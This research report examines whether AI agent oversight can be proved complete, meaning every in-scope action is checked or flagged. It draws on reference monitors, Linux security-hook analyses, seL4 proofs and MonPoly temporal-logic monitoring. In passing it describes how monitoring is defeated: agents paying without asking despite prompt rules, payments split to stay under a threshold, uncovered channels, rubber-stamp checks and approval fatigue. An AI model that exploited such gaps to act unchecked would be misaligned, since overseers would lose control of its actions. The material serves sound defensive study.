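# Completeness of reporting in AI oversight: can it be proved that every action is checked or flagged?

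## What it means for every action to be checked or flagged

Reporting is complete in a system for supervising a machine when every action covered by a stated rule either goes through a check or reaches someone who can examine it. Computer security researchers have studied a closely related property since the early 1970s. Completeness now also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, because an agent can act far faster than any person can watch.

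Suppose a firm connects such an agent to its mailbox and bank account so that it can answer suppliers, chase late deliveries and pay invoices. The in-scope actions, meaning those the firm's rule covers, are every payment and every email to an outside address. A check examines an action and ends in a verdict. A short program checks each payment by comparing the amount and account number with the purchase order, and a second language model checks each email for confidential material. If no check clears an action, for example because the purchase order is missing, a flag passes it to a clerk in the accounts department. The rule doesn't cover calendar entries and internal notes, so the firm has no guarantee about them.

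For one run of the agent, the property is:

*for every in-scope action a in the trace: checked(a) or flagged(a)*

The trace, τ, is the time-ordered record of events in that run. The requirement that every in-scope action be checked or flagged can be written as ∀a ∈ τ: inscope(a) → (checked(a) ∨ flagged(a)). A single payment that neither went through the program nor reached the clerk makes the formula false, and such an action is a gap.

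Testing the formula against yesterday's trace takes one pass, but the result holds only for yesterday. A proof has to cover every trace the system could produce, including those in which the email model times out or two payments go out at the same moment. The formula also covers only actions that appear in the trace. It can hold even if a payment missing from the trace was never checked or flagged, so the firm needs an independent record, such as the bank's statement, before it can rely on the result.

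The formula also leaves out time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties and financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which review after the fact may not be enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks only after an irreversible act, the exchange is notification rather than control. For this firm, then, checked(a) must mean that the check ended before the money left.

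### Why this takes less than a proof of safety

Proving that the agent does no harm would be more ambitious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches with that aim. Each has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification.

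Proving that an agent's emails do no harm requires a definition of harm and a model of how recipients may respond. A supplier who reads a message may ship the goods, cancel the contract or forward the message to a competitor. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that both the definition and the model are hard to obtain. They call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree, and note that whether a piece of advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. They also calculate how an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

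The best-known objection is that the scheme moves the difficulty to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody must still show that this model matches the real world, and that the effort would be better spent asking directly which threats are worrying and why. Andrew Dickson illustrated the point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* with the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

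*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. The paper adds that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

That works well for temperatures but is less convincing for people who read emails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. But a supplier might respond to a message in so many ways that the proof would probably either fail or rule out most emails. The main funder of this work, the British research agency ARIA, has meanwhile moved towards narrower targets. It had built its *Safeguarded AI* programme on these ideas, but announced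 a change of course because of the speed of AI progress (ARIA, 2025). The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

Completeness of reporting avoids most of this dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only specifications about a system's inputs and outputs, not about outcomes. Completeness is a specification of this kind. Its terms (action, check, flag) refer to events inside machinery that the firm itself has set up, so nobody has to define harm or predict a supplier's behavior. It resembles the guarantee for the lander's software, which Dickson accepts as real. The proof still makes one assumption about the world, that the agent has no other way to reach the bank. The guarantee is also very limited, because a system can satisfy the formula and still do any amount of damage, as long as the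 actions that cause it go through a check first.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, is the classic statement of the idea that every access must be checked. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the threat was that a legitimate user might write programs to get at files above his clearance. The study's remedy was a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

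Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can make its verdicts worthless. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635, failed all three. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, which ran mostly with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always in force. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and a number of attackers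 had already broken into it.

The same study explains why testing alone is not enough. "Tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, can reveal flaws, but if a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. None of the known teams had failed. The study's preface calls computer security an issue of completeness, and this report uses the word in the same sense.

Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the second of Anderson's requirements its current name, complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They pointed out that a system that saves time by remembering earlier verdicts must update them whenever the authority changes. If the firm's program approved a supplier in January and reuses that verdict in March, after a fraudster has changed the account number on file, the March payment has not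 been checked in this sense. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds a more basic condition for an AI agent, that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act without going through the check.

Complete mediation is stricter than completeness of reporting. It requires authorization before each access, whereas a flag to the clerk is enough for completeness of reporting, even if the action proceeds before the clerk answers. Many current agents have neither property. Their developers often put the rules in the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. An agent told to "ask before paying more than €1,000" may still pay without asking.

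Anderson noticed that if the system suspends the mechanism for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. This is the reasoning behind the trusted base, all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The firm's trusted base includes the program that compares invoices, the software that routes every payment to it, the store that holds the bank password, and the queue from which the clerk picks up flags. Anderson also assumed correct identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system for agents with a formally verified core, still relies on the code that carries calls to that core, the results of its scanners and the behaviour of outside tools. A proof of completeness therefore always shows that every in-scope action is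 checked or flagged only on the condition that the trusted base works.

Designers have to decide what a checking system does when part of it fails. If the program that compares invoices crashes, a system that fails open lets the payment through unchecked, creating a gap that nobody can see at the time. A system that fails closed refuses any action whose check cannot run, and ideally sends the clerk a flag. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a practical reason to base systems on permission rather than prohibition. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody complains about, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists forbidden actions lets one of them through, which can go unnoticed in ordinary use. The drawback of failing closed is that a crash in the checking program stops the firm from paying anybody.

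*Kairos* (2026) notes that even a monitor that never fails, if it can only release or refuse actions, can enforce only rules whose violation shows in the trace so far.

### Gaps, misses and flags that nobody acts on

A harmful payment can get past the firm's controls in several ways. Completeness rules out only gaps, which are channels that no check covers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages.

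An action may instead reach a check that wrongly lets it through. The formula is still true when this kind of miss occurs. Misses matter more as trained models take over the checking. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts an agent's system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, before they take effect. A fixed profile settles the routine requests, and a language model decides the rest by judging whether each is necessary and safe. The interception follows Anderson's design, but the verdict on an unclear case is only as good as the model, which is too large for anyone to analyse completely. People miss things too. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised agents actively, running tests and inspecting outputs, yet failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding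 defects varied a good deal.

Or the check may work, the flag may arrive, and the clerk may be on holiday.

Rates make the relative weight of these failures visible. Let coverage, the share of in-scope actions that reach a check or a flag, be c = 0.999. Let the detection rate, the share of harmful actions reaching a check that the check catches, be d = 0.90. Let r = 0.95 be the share of flags on which somebody acts in time. To keep the sum simple, suppose that every covered action goes to a check first and that a harmful one stops only if the check catches it and a person then acts on the flag. The share that escapes is

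1 − c × d × r = 1 − 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.146,

or about 14.6%. Per thousand harmful actions the losses fall as follows.

| How the action escapes | Calculation | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: no check or flag | 1 − c | 1 |
| Miss: the check passes it | c × (1 − d) | about 100 |
| Flag without a response | c × d × (1 − r) | about 45 |

Perfect coverage (c = 1) would barely reduce the share that escapes, leaving it at 14.5%. Raising the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.99 would cut it to about 6%. If the check can block an action without waiting for the clerk, the last row no longer applies and about 10% escape. These rates are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of the coverage that OpenAI and Anthropic achieve when they monitor their own agents.

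Multiplying the rates assumes independence, meaning that harmful actions are no more likely than harmless ones to fall into a gap, and flags about them are no more likely to go unanswered. An agent under an attacker's influence violates this assumption. Coverage of 0.999 leaves 100 out of 100,000 in-scope actions unseen. If the agent takes 100 harmful actions, all through the uncovered channel, none is caught and coverage is still 0.999. This is the best argument for wanting 100% coverage and a proof of it, even though the calculation above makes the last tenth of a percent look trivial.

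Failures at successive stages can also be correlated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent by approving or refusing its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A trained classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers stopped only 6, about 5%. Of those that it blocked, they stopped 137, about 15%. The testers therefore did worse on the commands that the classifier had missed, and a second check added less than its overall detection rate would suggest. Anthropic sells the product and was making the case for the classifier, and the testers were not risking their own code, so the 13.6% may be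 lower than a careful engineer would manage at work. These conditions explain the overlap in misses less easily.

### Empty ways of satisfying the property

A firm that wants the certificate without the supervision can easily get it, for example by defining the scope narrowly. If the rule covers only payments above €10,000, an agent that settles a €12,000 invoice in two €6,000 payments never takes an in-scope action. The formula is then true because there are no in-scope actions to check or flag.

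Narrowness can also arise in good faith. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's use of tools inside the operating system, claimed in its first version that 100% of 123 paths from agent to system passed through the checks. Its author later withdrew the claim. A recount found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and mediation was complete only for two named sets of functions. The revised claim is more useful because readers can see what it leaves out. A percentage is of little use without the list of paths behind it, since whoever draws up the list also sets the denominator.

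A check can cover every action and still be worthless. A program that approves every payment satisfies checked(a) for all of them. Human review can fail in the same way. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission requests in its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness, but together with the 13.6% from the experiment it suggests that many people click without reading. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include a human only to meet a formal requirement and were not designed to respect the human's judgment. Formal proof does not prevent this. The monitor in *Agenra* confirms that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

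The remaining option is to flag everything. Then flagged(a) is true for every action and no check has to return a verdict, but the clerk has to read every flag. At 2,000 flags a day and thirty seconds each, that takes nearly seventeen hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The paid testers in the experiment blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more requests. Extra flags can therefore make supervision worse while the formula stays true.

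An auditor can expose each of these tricks with a few more questions. The auditor can ask which channels the scope leaves out and how much time passes between a flag and a response. To measure the detection rate, the firm can plant harmful cases itself, as Anthropic's experimenters did. Each month it can add some forged invoices to the agent's work, with the real payment disabled, and count how many someone stops.

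## Operating-system kernels: Linux security checks and the seL4 proof

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware directly, and other programs must go through it to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Checks inside the kernel can therefore cover everything a program does to the outside world, even if a language model controls that program, provided that no path through the kernel skips them. Linux developers added such checks to a large existing kernel, and researchers have since searched it for missing checks. The designers of seL4, a kernel about a thousandth the size of Linux, set out to prove mathematically that it behaves as specified and keeps programs apart.

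### Checks that Linux developers placed by hand

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework of hooks, which are calls that developers insert into the kernel's code to run a check just before a sensitive operation. An administrator loads a module, such as SELinux or AppArmor, which permits or refuses each operation. Because the policy is in the module rather than the hook, organisations with different rules can use the same kernel. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, give the example of lseek, a request that moves the position at which a program will next read or write in an open file. The kernel looks up the file and calls the hook with that file as its argument. If the module refuses, the function exits before the kernel moves the position.

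A hook deep inside the kernel examines the very object that the operation will use. Putting every check at the system call interface, where programs' requests enter the kernel, would have been simpler, but a check there has only a file's name or number to go on, and the kernel may later resolve that number to a different file. However, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) point out in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that the kernel has no obvious single entrance at the depth of the hooks. Any function may touch a sensitive data structure, and a hook has to run before it does. The same three IBM researchers wrote both papers, and they thought it impractical to verify the placement by hand.

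### Finding missing checks with a type checker

Zhang and colleagues turned the problem into one that a type checker can solve. Type checkers read source code without running it and catch mistakes such as passing a piece of text to a function that expects a number. CQUAL, a tool for programs written in C, lets a programmer attach extra labels to types. The researchers used two labels and one rule:

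checked < unchecked

This makes *checked* a subtype of *unchecked*. A function that accepts unchecked files also accepts checked ones, but an unchecked file cannot be passed to a function that requires a checked one.

Every object of a sensitive type is labeled unchecked in the function where it first appears, and it becomes checked once the code calls a hook on it. Any function that reads or writes the contents of an object passed to it requires that object to be checked. CQUAL tracks these labels through all function calls. If some path reaches a sensitive operation without passing a hook, CQUAL reports a type error because an unchecked object arrives where the code requires a checked one. Deleting the hook from the lseek code would cause such an error.

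CQUAL gives a variable the same label throughout a function, so it cannot express that an object becomes checked partway through. The researchers worked around this with a script that adds a new variable, labelled "checked", after each hook and uses it instead of the old one from then on. They also extended the C compiler to confirm that the hook was not inside a loop or a condition, where the program might skip it. Scripts also did most of the labelling, because the kernel has too many objects to label by hand.

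The team ran the analysis on four parts of Linux 2.4.9: the file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes. It produced 524 type errors, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only update a usage counter or initialise a new object, and so need no authorization. The researchers reviewed the functions where the errors ended, excluded those they judged safe and reran the analysis, which left 126 errors.

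At least one error was a real security fault. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked the file up by its number and called the hook on it, but a later function looked the number up again and locked the file it found. The check was misplaced because nothing guaranteed that both lookups returned the same file. Later kernels contain the researchers' fix.

Other errors were harder to classify. When a program crashes, the kernel can save an image of the program's memory to a file. The kernel called a security hook when it created that file but not when it wrote to it, whereas it checks every write by an ordinary program. Whether this is a gap depends on whether the rule applies to the kernel's own actions.

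Zhang and colleagues' method is better understood as a search for gaps, though they describe their result as verifying complete mediation for key data structures. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the sensitive objects. More seriously, when the code obtained one object from a field inside another, CQUAL could treat the new object as already checked and so miss an error. The researchers knew of a remedy but had not yet implemented it. They also chose the twelve sensitive types themselves, including files, sockets and running tasks. They assumed that programs reach all other sensitive data through these types, and left whether programs could bypass them as a separate problem.

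### Watching which checks a running kernel makes

A code path can go through a hook that doesn't make the right check for the operation. Deleting a file, for example, requires three separate permissions on the directory that contains it. CQUAL can handle this with a separate label for each combination of checks, but someone first has to work out which checks each operation needs. The researchers took that information from the companion project, which recorded what a running kernel did.

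Edwards and colleagues had a modified compiler insert a logging call before each access to a sensitive data structure, while a security module logged each check. They then assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly, so that an inconsistency probably pointed to a mistake. One of their rules compares two recorded operations, a and b:

*if operation(a) = operation(b) and request(a) = request(b), then checks(a) = checks(b)*

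A request here is a system call and its inputs. If several code paths within the same request lead to the same operation, the operation must pass the same checks on each path before it runs.

On Linux 2.4.16, this approach revealed several missing checks. An old 16-bit version of the call that sets a process's groups had no hook, although the current version did. The kernel also had several routes for changing which process receives signals about a file, and some of them skipped the check. The kernel called a hook every time a program asked to read a file, but not when the program read a file it had mapped into its own memory. Developers fixed all of these except the last. For that one, they left the code unchanged and changed the conditions of the guarantee to require that any file needing a check at every read not be mapped into memory.

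A log covers only the code that ran. LMBench, a standard benchmark used in the experiment, exercised about 20% of the kernel, although the researchers also ran other programs. The misplaced check on file locking would have been hard to find from the log, because both lookups return the same file in ordinary programs. Reading the source code revealed it immediately. However, the log showed much more clearly than the source code which checks an operation normally passes.

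### Inferring the sensitive operations from the checks

The kernel had grown to 15.9 million lines of code and about 247,000 functions in the version that *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analysed, Linux 4.18.5 with nearly all its options switched on. About 115,000 places in the code made an indirect call, which runs whichever function a pointer holds at that moment. Following every path requires working out which functions those could be. The PeX tool did so for 92% of these calls, so its map of the kernel may lack paths that run through the rest.

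Nobody had written down which kernel functions need protection, so PeX inferred them. The researchers gave it 196 known permission checks, and it found another 88 functions that pass a request on to one of those. It then looked for calls that the kernel could reach only after a check, and treated the called functions as needing protection. It traced every path it could find from a user's program to each of these functions and issued a warning if the check was missing on any path. One warning concerned symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. The usual request to read a link went through a hook, but a request through the XFS file system could reach the same function without doing so.

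PeX produced 2,088 groups of warnings. After reviewing them by hand, the researchers reported 36 faults. Kernel developers confirmed 14, two of which were redundant checks rather than missing ones. The confirmed faults account for less than 1% of the groups, but the other 99% may include real faults. The researchers reported only what they felt able to judge, and suspected that they had overlooked real faults because they did not know the code as well as its developers.

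Several of the disputed reports involved disagreement about what the rule was. The kernel already required administrator privileges on the XFS route, and some developers thought that was enough. Others wanted the hook as well, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues agreed with them, because LSM is meant to limit the damage that even an administrator's compromised program can do. In another report, PeX found that the kernel loaded programs without calling a hook whose name suggests that it applies whenever the kernel reads a file. Developers replied that the hook was only for firmware and kernel modules, but the researchers found no documentation of this restriction, and they found other code that used the hook for other kinds of file.

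No analysis of source code can settle such an argument, because the code does not determine what the developers ought to protect. PeX also misses functions that developers forgot to protect on every path. It can detect a missing check on one of ten paths when the other nine have it, but if all ten lack the check, the function never enters the list of privileged functions and PeX has nothing to compare. The 2002 runtime analysis has the same weakness because it also relies on most of the hooks being right.

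Missing checks were still common in 2019. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019) reports 278 new ones in Linux. This count includes all kinds of security checks, not only permission checks. Maintainers accepted patches for 151 of them.

### seL4: from specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs outside the kernel. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and provides only basic mechanisms for managing memory, processor time and communication. File systems, networking and device drivers all run outside it. Programs gain access through capabilities, tokens kept by the kernel that each identify one object and the holder's rights over it. To use an object, a program has to invoke a capability for it. Authorization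 is therefore part of making a request, whereas in Linux a developer has to remember to insert it.

The proof has several parts and starts from a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel does in response to each request. The central theorem, functional correctness, is that the C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more", as the seL4 project puts it. The words "nothing more" matter for completeness because if the specification requires a capability for an operation and a path in the C code omits the test, the code can do something the specification does not allow, and the proof fails.

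The researchers also proved security properties of the specification. These properties carry over to the C code because the code does nothing that the specification rules out. The last link connects the C code to the binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. The compiler that produces the binary has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs, so a separate set of tools checks its output by proving that the binary has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. In configurations with this link, the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

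The security property closest to complete mediation is integrity, which means that an application cannot modify data without authorization. In simplified form, for any step that the kernel takes on behalf of a program p, and for every object x:

*changed(x) → authorised(p, x)*

The integrity theorem covers every change to anything that the mathematical model represents, including changes made by operations that nobody thought of as sensitive. The Linux analyses, by contrast, need somebody to identify the sensitive operations, or at least the checks that guard them. A companion theorem, confidentiality, concerns what an application can learn. It holds between the separate domains into which seL4's scheduler divides processor time, but not between every pair of threads (sequences of instructions that the kernel schedules separately).

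The proof also guards against leaving out part of the code by accident. *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, explains that every C function the kernel calls in the file under verification must have a proof or an explicit assumption, or the proof fails. The Linux tools gave no comparable signal when they could not follow a pointer or when a type was missing from their list.

Heiser estimates that the original proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. By his count, it needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He adds that the effort rises with the square of the specification's size. The version of Linux that PeX analysed had nearly 1,900 times as many lines as the C code that the original seL4 proof covered.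 If its specification were larger in the same proportion, and the work couldn't be divided into modules, a similar proof would take tens of millions of person-years.

Those costs date from when people wrote most of the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Cheaper proofs could make it feasible to verify much larger systems, but someone still has to choose which properties to prove and justify the proofs' assumptions.

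### What the seL4 proof leaves out

The proof in the original seL4 paper, Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Binary verification has since removed the need to trust the compiler in the configurations that have been verified this way. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the remaining assumptions in more detail. The Arm version has about 340 lines of assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, which the proof assumes are correct. It also assumes the correctness of about 1,200 lines of boot code that set up the kernel's initial state.

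Some of the assumptions concern hardware that the model represents only roughly. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, and the proof assumes that managing these copies does not affect the kernel's behavior, which is true if the kernel manages them correctly. Many devices, including network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that no such device is present or that none misbehaves, for instance by overwriting the kernel. In practice, the drivers for these devices need to be verified separately. Special hardware can restrict where a device may write, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes this hardware into account.

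The kernel's own access to memory also depends on virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of one another's memory. The seL4 team assumed that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel. They had to work out for themselves which conditions were necessary because, as they write, their machine-checked proof "doesn't force us to be complete at this point."

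The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The team knows this is false, because a program can learn something from how long another program takes, so the theorem covers only the channels in the model. Physical interference can defeat any of the theorems. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

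How much of the chain exists also depends on the processor and the settings. The proofs completed so far include the following.

| Configuration | Completed proofs |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on one type of board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
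| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness, except for an optimised route for frequent requests |

Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, announced two of these results in 2026: functional correctness for the real-time version on 29 June and confidentiality on 64-bit Arm on 21 August. The real-time version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor within strict time limits. All the proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core, while most servers and laptops use several. Work on a version for several cores is in progress.

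Andronick pointed out in the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, and that even a verified kernel does not guarantee a secure system. The integrity theorem requires that components meant to be isolated have no write access to each other. If a developer hands out capabilities carelessly, the kernel will enforce that insecure arrangement. To reduce this risk, the project created a language for describing which components hold which capabilities, and a program that sets up the system to match the description. The proof that the program does this correctly covers only some configurations.

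### Where the faults have turned up

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. The project is describing its own product, but outsiders can look for counterexamples because the code and proofs are open source. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware or the compiler.

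The July 2026 release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a missing check on 32-bit Arm, the architecture with the fullest set of proofs. When a program used an out-of-date capability to request cache maintenance on a page of memory, the kernel did not check whether the page was still in use at that address, and could crash as a result. The proofs assume that cache management does not affect the kernel's behaviour, so they could not reveal this fault. According to the same notes, the new proofs for the real-time version uncovered several other faults that the release fixed.

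The later release 17.0.0 followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, including some in verified configurations. The seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. The auditors knew where to look from the list of assumptions. An auditor of Linux has no such list and has to assume that a check could be missing anywhere in the 15.9 million lines.

In both kernels, though, the checking does not detect omissions from the part of the guarantee that people write. If Zhang and colleagues had left a thirteenth sensitive type of Linux object off their list, CQUAL would not have reported the omission. If a device can change memory in a way that seL4's model does not represent, the integrity proof still succeeds. The main practical difference is how much people have to get right. Linux's sensitive operations span thousands of functions and change from release to release,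 and its developers disagree about them. seL4's assumptions fit on a web page, and researchers are working to reduce them. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, describes efforts to model the hardware that translates memory addresses, to prove that the kernel can block leaks through timing, and to extend the proofs to several cores.

Heiser points out that people's expectations of a kernel are informal, so nobody can prove that the specification captures all of them. The seL4 team therefore still tests the verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

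The firm with the invoice-paying agent could run the agent as one component on seL4 and give it a single channel, to the program that compares invoices with purchase orders. Only that program would have a channel to the network driver. Heiser describes a similar layout, in which untrusted components can communicate only through a trusted one that acts as a firewall. If the assumptions about hardware and set-up hold, the agent could then send data to the bank only through the checking program. However, the kernel would not distinguish payments from other messages. If the firm also let the agent send emails through the checking program, and the bank accepted instructions by email, the program would have to identify such an email as a payment.

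## Reporting rules written in logic and checked by a monitor

seL4 can force an agent's payments and emails through one checking program, but the kernel keeps no record of whether a clerk received a flag the next day. Runtime verification can test rules about the order and timing of events. A program called a monitor reads a system's trace, either while the system runs or afterwards from a log, and compares it with a rule written in formal logic. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, describe more than a decade of work on one family of monitors. It began with MonPoly and now includes VeriMon, whose algorithm they have proved correct. A monitor needs no model of the system it watches, so it can handle systems far too complex to verify, including ones in which people take part. The drawback is that its verdicts apply only to the run it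 has read.

### From a bank's reporting rule to the firm's

MonPoly's rules are formulas of metric first-order temporal logic. The logic is first-order because a rule can cover every customer, payment or reviewer, however many appear in the trace. It is temporal because a rule can refer to earlier and later events, and metric because the rule can set limits on the time between them. Basin, Klaedtke and Müller (2010) illustrated it with rules for security and compliance, some of them for banks. One of the simplest, which appears in Basin's slides, *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, requires a bank to report every transaction above a threshold within five days:

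*ALWAYS ∀c, t, a: (trans(c, t, a) ∧ a > th) → EVENTUALLY[0,6) report(t)*

The event trans(c, t, a) means customer c carried out transaction t for amount a, and th is the threshold. The interval [0,6) includes 0 but not 6, so if the clock counts whole days, the report may come on the same day or up to five days later. Actual reporting law is more complicated.

The bank rules also look backwards. In one of them, an employee must have authorised a large transaction between 2 and 20 days before it took place, which the formula expresses as ONCE[2,21). The firm with the invoice-paying agent can combine the two directions. Its rule, that every action is checked before it runs or flagged within 24 hours, becomes:

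*ALWAYS ∀a: run(a) → (ONCE checked(a) ∨ EVENTUALLY[0,24] flagged(a))*

Here run(a) means that the agent carried out the in-scope action a. For MonPoly, a trace is a sequence of time points, each with a finite set of events and a time stamp, measured here in hours. ONCE checked(a) is true at a time point if checked(a) occurs there or at any earlier one. EVENTUALLY[0,24] flagged(a) is true if flagged(a) occurs there or at a later time point whose time stamp is at most 24 hours greater. For large payments and other irreversible actions, the firm would remove the option of flagging and require the check.

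The definition of ONCE includes the current time point. If the logging software records an email and its check at the same time point, the formula is true even if the email went out first. The firm therefore has to record them at separate time points, in the order they happened.

MonPoly can also add up amounts over a period. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, gives a rule requiring each user's withdrawals over 30 days to total less than 10,000. A similar rule would catch an agent that splits an invoice to stay under a limit, because the limit would apply to the total.

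### Running the rule over a short trace

Suppose the agent sends three emails to outside addresses. A language model checks the first one before it leaves. The model times out on the second, which goes out unchecked, and the clerk receives a flag the same day. It times out on the third as well, but the flag gets lost, and somebody checks the email only the next day.

| Hour | Event | Effect on the rule |
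|---|---|---|
| 0 | checked(1) | The monitor stores the check |
| 1 | run(1) | Satisfied by the stored check |
| 3 | run(2) | No check, so a flag must arrive by hour 27 |
| 5 | run(3) | No check, so a flag must arrive by hour 29 |
| 20 | flagged(2) | Satisfied for email 2 |
| 30 | checked(3) | Deadline for email 3 has passed: violation |

The check at hour 30 does not help, because ONCE looks back from hour 5, when the email went out.

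MonPoly gets this result by negating the rule and searching for actions that satisfy the negation:

*run(a) ∧ ¬ONCE checked(a) ∧ ¬EVENTUALLY[0,24] flagged(a)*

At each time point, the monitor takes the set of actions that ran, removes those with an earlier check, and then removes those flagged in the next 24 hours. At hour 3 the set is {2}. Only email 1 has an earlier check, but email 2 is flagged in the next 24 hours, so nothing is left. At hour 5 the set is {3}, and removing emails 1 and 2 in the same way leaves {3}. The monitor outputs the time point and the email's number, so the firm can see which email broke the rule and when.

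The calculation works because run(a) limits the search to a finite set. Without it, infinitely many unchecked values of a would satisfy the formula, and MonPoly rejects such formulas. The ONCE in the rule has no time limit, so the monitor may have to store every check it has read. With ONCE[0,24], it could discard checks after a day, but the rule would then no longer count checks more than a day old.

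The violation became certain once hour 29 had passed, but the monitor could report it only when the next event arrived, at hour 30. If the next event had arrived at hour 200, the monitor would have reported the violation then. If the system sent an event every hour just to show the time, most of that delay would disappear.

### "Eventually" and "within 24 hours"

Without the time limit, the rule would require only that somebody eventually flag each unchecked email. No trace could show a violation, because even after a year without a flag for email 3, the flag might still arrive the next day. A trace also couldn't show that the agent will always comply, because the agent might send another unchecked email.

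Once the trace has passed hour 29 without a flag, it has broken the 24-hour rule, and no later event can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a trace a bad prefix, and they call a rule a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with one. (The word "safety" here has nothing to do with harm.) MonPoly and related monitors accept only formulas that limit how far ahead the monitor has to look, so that every violation can be detected after a finite time. If a firm's policy says "the clerk will be informed" without giving a deadline, an auditor can never find a violation, because the clerk could still be informed later.

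### Stopping, holding back and causing actions

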